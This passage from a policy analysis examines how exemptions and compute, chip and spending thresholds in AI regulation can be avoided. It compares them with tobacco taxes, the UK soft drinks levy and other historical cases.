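Charging exempt producers for the harm they cause is another way to narrow the gap in burden between firms just below a threshold and firms just above it. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes* (Kaplow 2013), an earlier draft of the work on exemptions discussed above, adds charges on output to the model. If exempt and regulated firms each pay for the harm their own output does, the government can let them choose whether to be regulated, and their choices will be best for society. A compulsory threshold then does no damage as long as it lies in a range of sizes that no firm would choose. The regulator must know the harm per unit of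 output, which nobody knows for chips or training runs.

### What officials add together

How well a quantity limit works depends on the unit it applies to. Suppose a buyer wants 3,000 chips but needs a licence to buy more than 1,000.

| Unit for the limit | How the buyer could still get 3,000 | What an honest seller has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| One shipment | Order four shipments of 750 | Nothing beyond the order |
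| One customer in a year | Buy over four years, or set up four companies | The customer's other purchases that year |
| Linked data centres | Rent in four centres that don't share work | Which centres operate as one system |
| Corporate group | Use companies with no visible common owner | Who owns and controls the customer |

Applying a threshold to a larger unit, such as a corporate group, makes it harder to evade by splitting purchases. But it also requires sellers to know more, and no seller can see what its competitors have sold to the same group. Only the government could add up those sales, so a group-wide threshold needs central reporting to work well. If hardly any lawful transactions are small, it is simpler to remove the threshold so that the rule covers every transaction, as the DEA did for pseudoephedrine.

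Training compute raises the same problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could leave out substantial parts of their work if regulators counted only the final training run, or ignored repeated computation and abandoned branches. It also recommends counting the larger "teacher" models that new models learn from. A broader count would make it harder to hide work from regulators, but a developer that experiments a lot would reach the threshold with a weaker model than one that needed fewer experiments.

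Counting rules also differ between jurisdictions. The EU's one-third allowance for modifying someone else's model grows with the model. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a fixed amount, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The bill treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. A fixed amount removes the advantage of starting from the largest available model, but it becomes outdated as training methods improve.

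### Checking what exempt goods are used for

An exemption that depends on use needs some way to detect a change of use, like the red dye that marks untaxed diesel in America. A server looks the same whether it ranks videos or trains a language model, so to detect a change in how chips are used, regulators would need records of the work the chips do.

In the earlier example, a dishonest data-centre operator gained $50,000 per chip by misusing the exemption and faced a 5% chance of losing $200,000. To deter it, the government would have to raise the chance of detection to 25%, or the loss to $1 million. Regular reports help only if someone compares them with evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as a visit or the chips' own logs.

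Exclusive-use conditions, like the one for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, are easier to check because an inspector only has to find one forbidden job. They also waste equipment. If a recommender system keeps a company's chips busy 60% of the time and the company can't use them for anything else, each useful hour costs two-thirds more than on fully used chips. Exempting mixed use would avoid this waste, but an inspector would have to measure how much of each kind of work the chips did.

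### Room for surprises

However well officials choose a threshold, someone will eventually design a product they didn't foresee. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes legal rules, which fix the details in advance, from standards, which state a general aim and leave a regulator or court to apply it afterwards. "No chip above 4,800 TPP" is a rule, and "no chip that would significantly help a foreign military" is a standard.

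The choice between a rule and a standard depends partly on who has to work out what the law requires, and when. Officials work out a rule once, before anyone acts, whereas a standard leaves each company to predict what a court or regulator will decide. If the analysis costs $2 million for a rule and $50,000 per case for a standard, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 40 cases. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates this question from how detailed the law should be. A rule can draw many fine distinctions and a standard can be crude, so a particular rule may be easy to game only because it is too simple.

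#### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause supplements a rule with a standard that officials apply case by case. They can disregard the form of an arrangement if its purpose or combined effect is to get round a threshold. Similarly, the economic substance doctrine in American tax law lets courts ignore transactions that change nothing of substance except the tax bill. Evidence that the doctrine works is mostly anecdotal.

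Such a clause suits artificial splitting, as when one buyer places orders through 59 companies that exist only on paper. It is much less suitable for redesigned products. The H20 was slower than the H100 and real customers wanted it, even though Nvidia chose its speed with the threshold in mind. If a purpose clause covered every product designed to comply, companies could never rely on the published threshold. A clause based only on combined effect avoids arguments about intent, but it could also penalise ten unrelated customers who happen to use the same data centre.

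#### Notices, designation and updates

Under a notification band, like the one in the 2023 chip rule, an honest seller only has to file a form and wait. Designation goes further and lets a regulator cover a particular model or chip that falls below the threshold. The United States did this in April 2025 with "is informed" letters, which tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that had not needed one before. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all received them. The letters closed the gap quickly but cost Nvidia heavily, as it had already built stock for a market that was lawful at the time.

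Companies can plan more easily for scheduled updates. Triolo, a consultant and critic of the controls, argues that fixed limits quickly fall behind the industry and that chip limits should rise with the frontier. One of his examples is the October 2022 limit on chip manufacturing, which treated 14- and 16-nanometre processes as advanced when leading factories had reached 7 and 5. But a limit that automatically follows the frontier may exempt products that are still dangerous.

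Regulators differ in their legal power to update thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. Announcing an update gives buyers a reason to stock up before a limit falls, or to delay a purchase until it rises.

Advance rulings can restore some certainty. *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on tax law, lists four instruments for drawing lines: general rules, decisions in individual disputes, private letter rulings and licences. In a private letter ruling, the tax authority tells one taxpayer how the law will apply to a planned transaction. A chip regulator could similarly review a design before the manufacturer spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. However, the manufacturer could then submit one design after another until it found the weakest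 one that officials would reject.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace compute thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which regulators could update. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that basing rules on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring new duties. This objection is strong when the developer runs the tests but weaker when a government laboratory does.

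They propose regulating the companies at the frontier. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it guards research secrets, screens staff and uses unreleased models internally.

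Regulating large developers rather than individual models would close several gaps in training-compute thresholds. A large developer couldn't escape the rules by training a smaller model and using more computation per answer, or by linking many small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the developer could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or running. And because only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, nearly all others would be exempt.

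A group that spends $1.8 billion could try to avoid a spending threshold by putting $900 million in each of two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because the firms are so few and well known. This is fairly convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for independent companies that share research without a common owner, or for a large technology company that books part of its AI spending under cloud services.

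Small firms with strong models expose a more serious gap. At the earlier rental price of $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion buys almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly nine times California's compute threshold, so a company could train a very large model and still be exempt. Triolo notes that DeepSeek had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released R1. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer.

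Spending is still a better test than revenue, because it also covers a well-funded start-up that hasn't earned anything yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combining tests. A law that applied to any developer that crossed either the spending or the compute threshold would cover both the large company with an efficient model and the small company with a huge one, but it would miss a small company with a small but dangerous model. Requiring both, as California does with compute and revenue, leaves out all three kinds of company.

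### Two designs for one control

Suppose buyers in some country place 1,000 orders a year for fast AI chips, 50 of them for a harmful purpose. They also place 4,000 orders for mid-range chips, all of them harmless so far. Each licence application costs an honest buyer $3,000, and officials refuse every harmful order they recognise. Each harmful order for fast chips does one unit of harm.

The narrow design requires a licence only if a chip exceeds both a speed threshold and a memory threshold. A manufacturer soon sells a mid-range chip with full speed but slower memory that is 80% as useful for the harmful purpose as a controlled chip. Of the 50 harmful buyers, 40 switch to it and 10 give up. The broad design requires a licence if a chip exceeds either threshold, so it also covers the mid-range chip. Under this design, 10 of the 50 buy slow chips that are 20% as useful, 10 get controlled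 chips by lying about their purpose, and 30 give up.

| | Narrow design | Broad design |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from honest buyers | 950 | 4,950 |
| Cost to honest buyers | $2.85 million | $14.85 million |
| Harm through exempt chips | 40 × 0.8 = 32 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Harm through false applications | 0 | 10 |
| Harm prevented, out of 50 | 18 (36%) | 38 (76%) |

The broad design prevents 20 more units of harm and costs honest buyers $12 million more, or $600,000 for each extra unit prevented. It also turns some lawful avoidance into evasion, because harmful buyers who still want good chips now have to lie to get them.

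The result depends heavily on how useful the redesigned chip is for the harmful purpose. If it were only 30% as useful and the same 40 buyers still accepted it, the harm through exempt chips under the narrow design would fall from 32 units to 12. The narrow design would then prevent as much harm as the broad one at about a fifth of the cost.

The government could also keep the broad coverage but replace the full application for mid-range chips with a notice that costs $300 to file. Honest buyers would then pay about $4 million in total. To prevent as much harm as before, officials would have to pick out most of the 40 harmful orders from more than 4,000 notices.

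## Where the comparisons fail

Most of the evidence on exemptions comes from taxes, or from controls on goods that people smoke, drink or burn. AI rules differ from these in several ways, some of which make a gap in an AI rule less worrying than the history of tobacco suggests, and some more worrying.

### A levy that rewards avoidance

A tax office loses money on every pound of tobacco that moves to a lower rate, but a security control still works when a buyer switches to an exempt chip that is too weak for the dangerous work. The UK's soft drinks levy resembles such a control, because the government wanted manufacturers to avoid the levy by using less sugar.

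The UK government announced its soft drinks levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on those with 5 g to 8 g, and nothing below 5 g. Pure fruit juice, drinks that are at least 75% milk, and small producers were exempt. According to the government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million. The paper treats the shortfall as evidence that manufacturers cut sugar faster than expected. By contrast, when American tobacco companies moved to a lower-taxed product, auditors counted the missing revenue as a loss.

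*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) measured the change in sugar using 209,637 observations of drinks on three supermarkets' websites between September 2015 and February 2019. The study extended the trend from before the announcement and compared it with what happened, then did the same for exempt drinks, which the levy should not have affected.

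The share of drinks eligible for the levy that were above the 5 g threshold fell from 51.7% before the announcement to 15.4% in February 2019, 33.8 percentage points below the extended trend. The share of exempt drinks above 5 g was also 7.9 points below its trend. If the same background change affected both groups, the levy's effect was about 26 points, which is still large.

These figures count each product once, however well it sells. In *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023) looked at what about 22,000 households a week, on average, brought home. Their paper corrects a retracted version that had weighted the households wrongly. The table gives the changes one year after the levy began, compared with the earlier trend.

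| Sugar per 100 ml | Change in volume, per household per week | Change in sugar, per household per week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 g or more | −141 ml | −16.2 g |
| 5 g to 8 g | −171 ml | −11.5 g |
| Below 5 g | +686 ml | +19.2 g |

The volume of untaxed drinks rose by more than twice as much as the volume of taxed drinks fell. But the extra untaxed drinks contained about 2.8 g of sugar per 100 ml, compared with 8.9 g in the taxed drinks they replaced, so h was about 0.3. Sugar from taxed drinks fell by 27.7 g and sugar from untaxed drinks rose by 19.2 g, so net prevention was about 31%. This figure is rough because each change comes from a separate model with its own margin of error.

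Estimates of the overall benefit differ. Rogers and colleagues found that sugar from all soft drinks fell by 2.7%, or about 3.3 g per person per week. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026), a report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, cites an estimate of 18 kilocalories per person per day, nearly ten times as much. Part of the gap probably comes from the baseline. Purchases of the sugariest drinks were already falling steeply before 2016, and Rogers and colleagues assume that the decline would have continued.

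Many manufacturers stopped just below the threshold. The share of soft drinks, by volume, with 4.5 g to 5 g of sugar rose from 2% to 10%, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, went from 10.3 g of sugar to 4.7 g (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*). In January 2028 the government will lower the threshold to 4.5 g and extend the levy to milk-based drinks with added sugar, but the institute expects the two changes together to reduce intake by only about 0.3 kilocalories per person per day. A manufacturer whose drink has 4.9 g can escape the levy again by cutting the sugar by about a tenth. The drink's price then stays the same, so customers have no new reason to switch to a diet drink.

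Bunching is therefore fairly harmless when reaching the threshold requires a large reduction, as it did for Irn-Bru and for Nvidia's H20 chip, which has 85% less processor speed than the H100. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that trims a training run by only a fifth.

The comparison with sugar is also limited, because sugar causes the harm directly and manufacturers can replace it with sweeteners while keeping the taste customers want. With AI models, ordinary customers and people planning misuse often want the same abilities. A developer that uses better methods to get the same ability from less compute has reduced what the law measures without reducing the danger. Chips fall in between, because a slower processor is worse for training, but the H20's fast memory made it good at running models.

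### Few developers, many downloaders

Only five to ten American companies train frontier models, whereas millions of Americans smoke. A regulator can identify all of these companies and ask each one what it is training, so secret evasion is much harder for them than it was for a trucker burning heating oil.

Being able to see avoidance doesn't help much if it is lawful, though. American officials could see the shift to pipe tobacco in their own monthly figures, but Congress had still not closed the gap sixteen years later.

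Having few developers can also leave gaps between models' compute levels where a threshold could be set. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that frontier models tended to arrive in waves, with several companies' models using similar amounts of compute. A threshold between two waves would have had no models close to it. Such gaps are probably disappearing, since Kumar and Manning forecast that dozens of models will be spread above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

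Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of possible misusers is closer to the number of smokers. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Fines and lawsuits may also fail to deter small firms that could never pay, as Kaplow points out. Kaplow cites work by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries subject to liability. Someone who modifies a published model at home has even fewer assets to pay with.

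### A new label or a new chip

Chip rules ought to be harder to avoid than tobacco rules, because tobacco companies could switch products by printing a new label, while a new chip needs engineers, testing and factory time. But the difference is smaller than it looks. Nvidia announced the H800 about five months after the October 2022 rule, because it only had to slow the connections on a chip it already made. By comparison, drinks companies told the UK government that they needed at least two years to change a fizzy drink's recipe.

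The cost of a redesign also matters less when a company sells many units. If adapting a chip cost $100 million and the company sold a million, the redesign would add $100 to the cost of each chip, less than 1% of the H20's price of about $12,000.

The buyer bears the larger cost, needing nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training. Smokers who switched to pipe-tobacco cigarettes did not need several times as many. The tobacco comparison is therefore a poor guide to chips that a manufacturer has seriously weakened. It fits rented chips better, because the customer still gets to use the restricted chip and changes little more than a contract.

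### Small harms and rare disasters

If a tobacco tax prevents half of the smoking it targets, it prevents roughly half of the harm. A single use of an AI model could in principle do enormous damage, so a small amount of evasion may matter more for AI rules than for a tobacco tax.

Suppose a dangerous model would give each of 100 groups a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a rule keeps the model from 90 of them. Net prevention is 90% by the earlier formula, which counts average harm. But the chance of at least one disaster falls only from nearly 100% to about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If each group's chance were 0.1%, the same rule would cut that risk from about 9.5% to 1%. A leaky rule therefore removes a much larger share of the risk when each group is very unlikely to succeed than when each has a substantial chance.

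A small leak of chips may do little harm when the misuse needs scale. A government that needs 10,000 linked chips to train a model can't train it on 500 smuggled ones. But it can run a finished model on those 500, so the leak matters if someone else has published a good enough model.

### Goods that don't run out

AI chips last for years and model weights last indefinitely, so those that get through a gap in the rules can keep causing harm after a government closes it. Cologne bought to drink and heating oil bought to run engines are used up, so the harm from them stops soon after the gap is closed.

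Suppose 100 units of some product pass through a gap in the rules every month for three years before officials close it. If users use up each unit within a month, at most about 100 are still in use when the gap closes. If the units are chips that last five years, all 3,600 are still in use. If the product is a set of model weights, one copy would have been enough, and closing the gap changes nothing for those who already have the weights.

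Among failures of AI governance, Barnett rates losing track of chips as "difficult" to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible". Even a developer that wanted to withdraw a model might be unable to prove to other governments that it had deleted every copy.

Waiting for evidence of diversion was reasonable for cold medicine because officials could still act usefully after the first seizures. Waiting is riskier for chips and may be useless for weights. The nearest precedent for weights is 1990s encryption software, which people abroad could keep and copy no matter what the United States did next.

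### Thresholds that age

A drink with 4.9 g of sugar per 100 ml is as sugary now as it was in 2018, and the UK will have kept its 5 g threshold for nearly ten years when it changes in 2028. But inflation reduced the real value of the levy's rates, which stayed the same from 2018 to 2025 while prices rose by 27% between 2018 and 2024, according to HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025).

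A compute threshold goes out of date much faster than a tax threshold. Even at the slowest pace Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. Nobody knows whether the pace will last that long, but a compute threshold clearly needs review more often than the comparison with tax suggests. Barnett adds that controls based on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

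Fast progress also makes a short delay more valuable. Keeping smokers from cheap tobacco for six months would achieve little, but a six-month delay could give software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model can find.

### Buyers backed by a state

A smoker who switched to pipe tobacco saved about $9 a carton, and presumably wouldn't have switched if it had been much more trouble. A government that wants a weapon or an intelligence tool may accept far higher costs. In the earlier data-centre example, a refused buyer kept using exempt chips unless adapting the software cost more than $30,000 per chip. A military programme that valued the same work at $200,000 per chip would keep using them until adapting the software cost that much.

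Punishment also has little effect on a foreign government. An American court can jail a smuggler or fine a data-centre operator, but it cannot punish the ministry that ordered the chips. Methamphetamine traffickers are the closest older comparison because they deliberately looked for each new gap in the rules, though the police could arrest them.

Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and may be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. These are good reasons to think that the comparison with consumer taxes understates the danger from state-backed buyers.

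But a government may also turn down chips it could lawfully buy. In 2026, China held up imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved, apparently to protect its own chip industry. Smokers have no similar reason to refuse cheap tobacco, so the usual assumption that buyers take whatever a gap in the rules allows can be wrong for chips.

### Exemptions that caused no scandal

The well-known cases make exemptions seem to fail more often than they do, because no one has a reason to write a report about an exemption that isn't abused. Auditors wrote about pipe tobacco because the Treasury was losing money. The Drug Enforcement Administration had to justify closing exemptions, so it described how traffickers used them.

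Research on crime has the same problem, but one review covered 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks or lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the observations, and nearby crime also fell in 27%. Committing a burglary elsewhere isn't the same as buying an exempt product, but these figures make it hard to assume that displacement is the normal result.

The soft drinks levy exempts milk drinks and fruit juice, but this apparently caused little switching to them. Rogers and colleagues found no clear change in the sugar that households bought in either. For juice, they estimated a rise of 2.6 g a week, with a range from a fall of 0.5 g to a rise of 5.7 g. Even a rise of 5.7 g would replace only about a fifth of the sugar lost from taxed drinks. The milk figures are less informative because they include plain milk, which could hide a rise in milkshakes.

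The exemption caused a different problem by leaving existing sugar in place. Luick and colleagues followed products at one supermarket chain until March 2020. Of 87 eligible drinks with at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, 52 fell below that level, compared with three of 175 exempt drinks. But the exemption did not draw many buyers to the exempt drinks. Milk and juice are poor substitutes for cola, and customers who wanted to avoid the levy could easily buy a diet version.

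A second example is methadone, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction. An overdose can kill, so American patients usually had to take it at a clinic five or six days a week. In March 2020 the government let clinics give stable patients up to 28 days' supply to take home, and less stable patients up to 14. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* cites published findings that more patients received take-home doses with no adverse effect on outcomes, including fatal overdoses. The government made the change permanent in 2024.

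Overdose deaths don't directly measure how much methadone patients sold or gave away, and the pandemic complicates any comparison over time. Still, the methadone exception had features that many failed exemptions lacked, since clinics knew each patient by name, chose who qualified and could stop the supply. Published weights have none of these features, while the November 2026 exclusion for data-centre companies with American owners has some, because exporters must report who receives the chips.

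The known cases can also leave out failures that nobody recorded. Sellers kept no records of pseudoephedrine sales below the old reporting threshold, so the lack of known abuse there proved very little. Similarly, an AI exemption with no known abuse may be working well, or officials may be unable to see what passes through it.

### The older cases and the AI rules side by side

The next table rates each case, by judgement rather than measurement, on four questions: how well the exempt item serves the harmful use, how much it costs to switch to it, how easily officials can see the switch, and how far closing the gap later stops the use of what has already got through.

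| Case | Quality as a substitute | Switching cost | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe tobacco and heavier cigars | High: nearly the same product | Low: a new label or slightly more weight | High: tax records showed monthly sales | High: smokers use up the stock |
| Russian cologne and tinctures | Medium: strong alcohol, but unpleasant and sometimes poisonous | Low: cheap and widely sold | Low: sellers declared them as cosmetics or medicines | High: drinkers use up the stock |
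| Heating oil in trucks | High: any diesel engine burns it | Low: false paperwork | Low: it looked like taxed diesel before the dye | High: engines burn it |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | High: tablets yield the same drug | Medium: laboratories needed new suppliers and methods | Low: exempt sales left no records | High: laboratories use up the stock |
| Computers in the 1990s | Medium: clusters were bad at some military work | Medium: clusters were hard to operate | Low: buyers needed no licence for the parts | Medium: machines lasted for years but became outdated |
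| Encryption in the 1990s | High: the printed code was the same program | Low: scanning and proofreading | Low: nobody recorded who had copies | Low: copies stayed abroad |
| UK soft drinks | Low: much less sugar | Medium: a new recipe | High: labels show the sugar content | High: shoppers use up the stock |
| **AI:** limits on chips | Medium: the H20 was bad for training but good for running models | Medium: a redesign, and more chips per buyer | High: makers publish specifications | Medium: chips last for years but become outdated |
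| **AI:** limits on rented computing | High: the customer uses the restricted chip | Low: a new contract or a false description of the work | Medium: operators know their customers but not always their work | High: the operator can end the rental |
| **AI:** training thresholds | High: a model just below the line is nearly as able | Low: a slightly smaller run | Medium: developers are known but report their own figures | Medium: regulators can add duties later, but can't recall published weights |
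| **AI:** exemptions for published weights | Medium: published models have usually trailed the best closed ones | Low: a download and a few GPUs | Low: nobody knows who has copies | Low: nobody can recall copies |

The last table lists the questions on which each older case and each AI rule have the same rating, for the reasons given above.

| Older case | Chips | Rented computing | Training thresholds | Published weights |
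|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe tobacco and cigars | Visibility | Substitute, switching, reversibility | Substitute, switching | Switching |
| Cologne and tinctures | Substitute | Switching, reversibility | Switching | Substitute, switching, visibility |
| Heating oil | None | Substitute, switching, reversibility | Substitute, switching | Switching, visibility |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Switching | Substitute, reversibility | Substitute | Visibility |
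| Computers | Substitute, switching, reversibility | None | Reversibility | Substitute, visibility |
| Encryption | None | Substitute, switching | Substitute, switching | Switching, visibility, reversibility |
| Soft drinks | Switching, visibility | Reversibility | None | None |

Counting matches is crude, because one difference can outweigh three similarities. Cologne matches published weights on three questions, but it gets used up and weights do not. None of these cases matches training thresholds on more than two questions, so predictions about how developers will respond to those thresholds have the weakest historical support.
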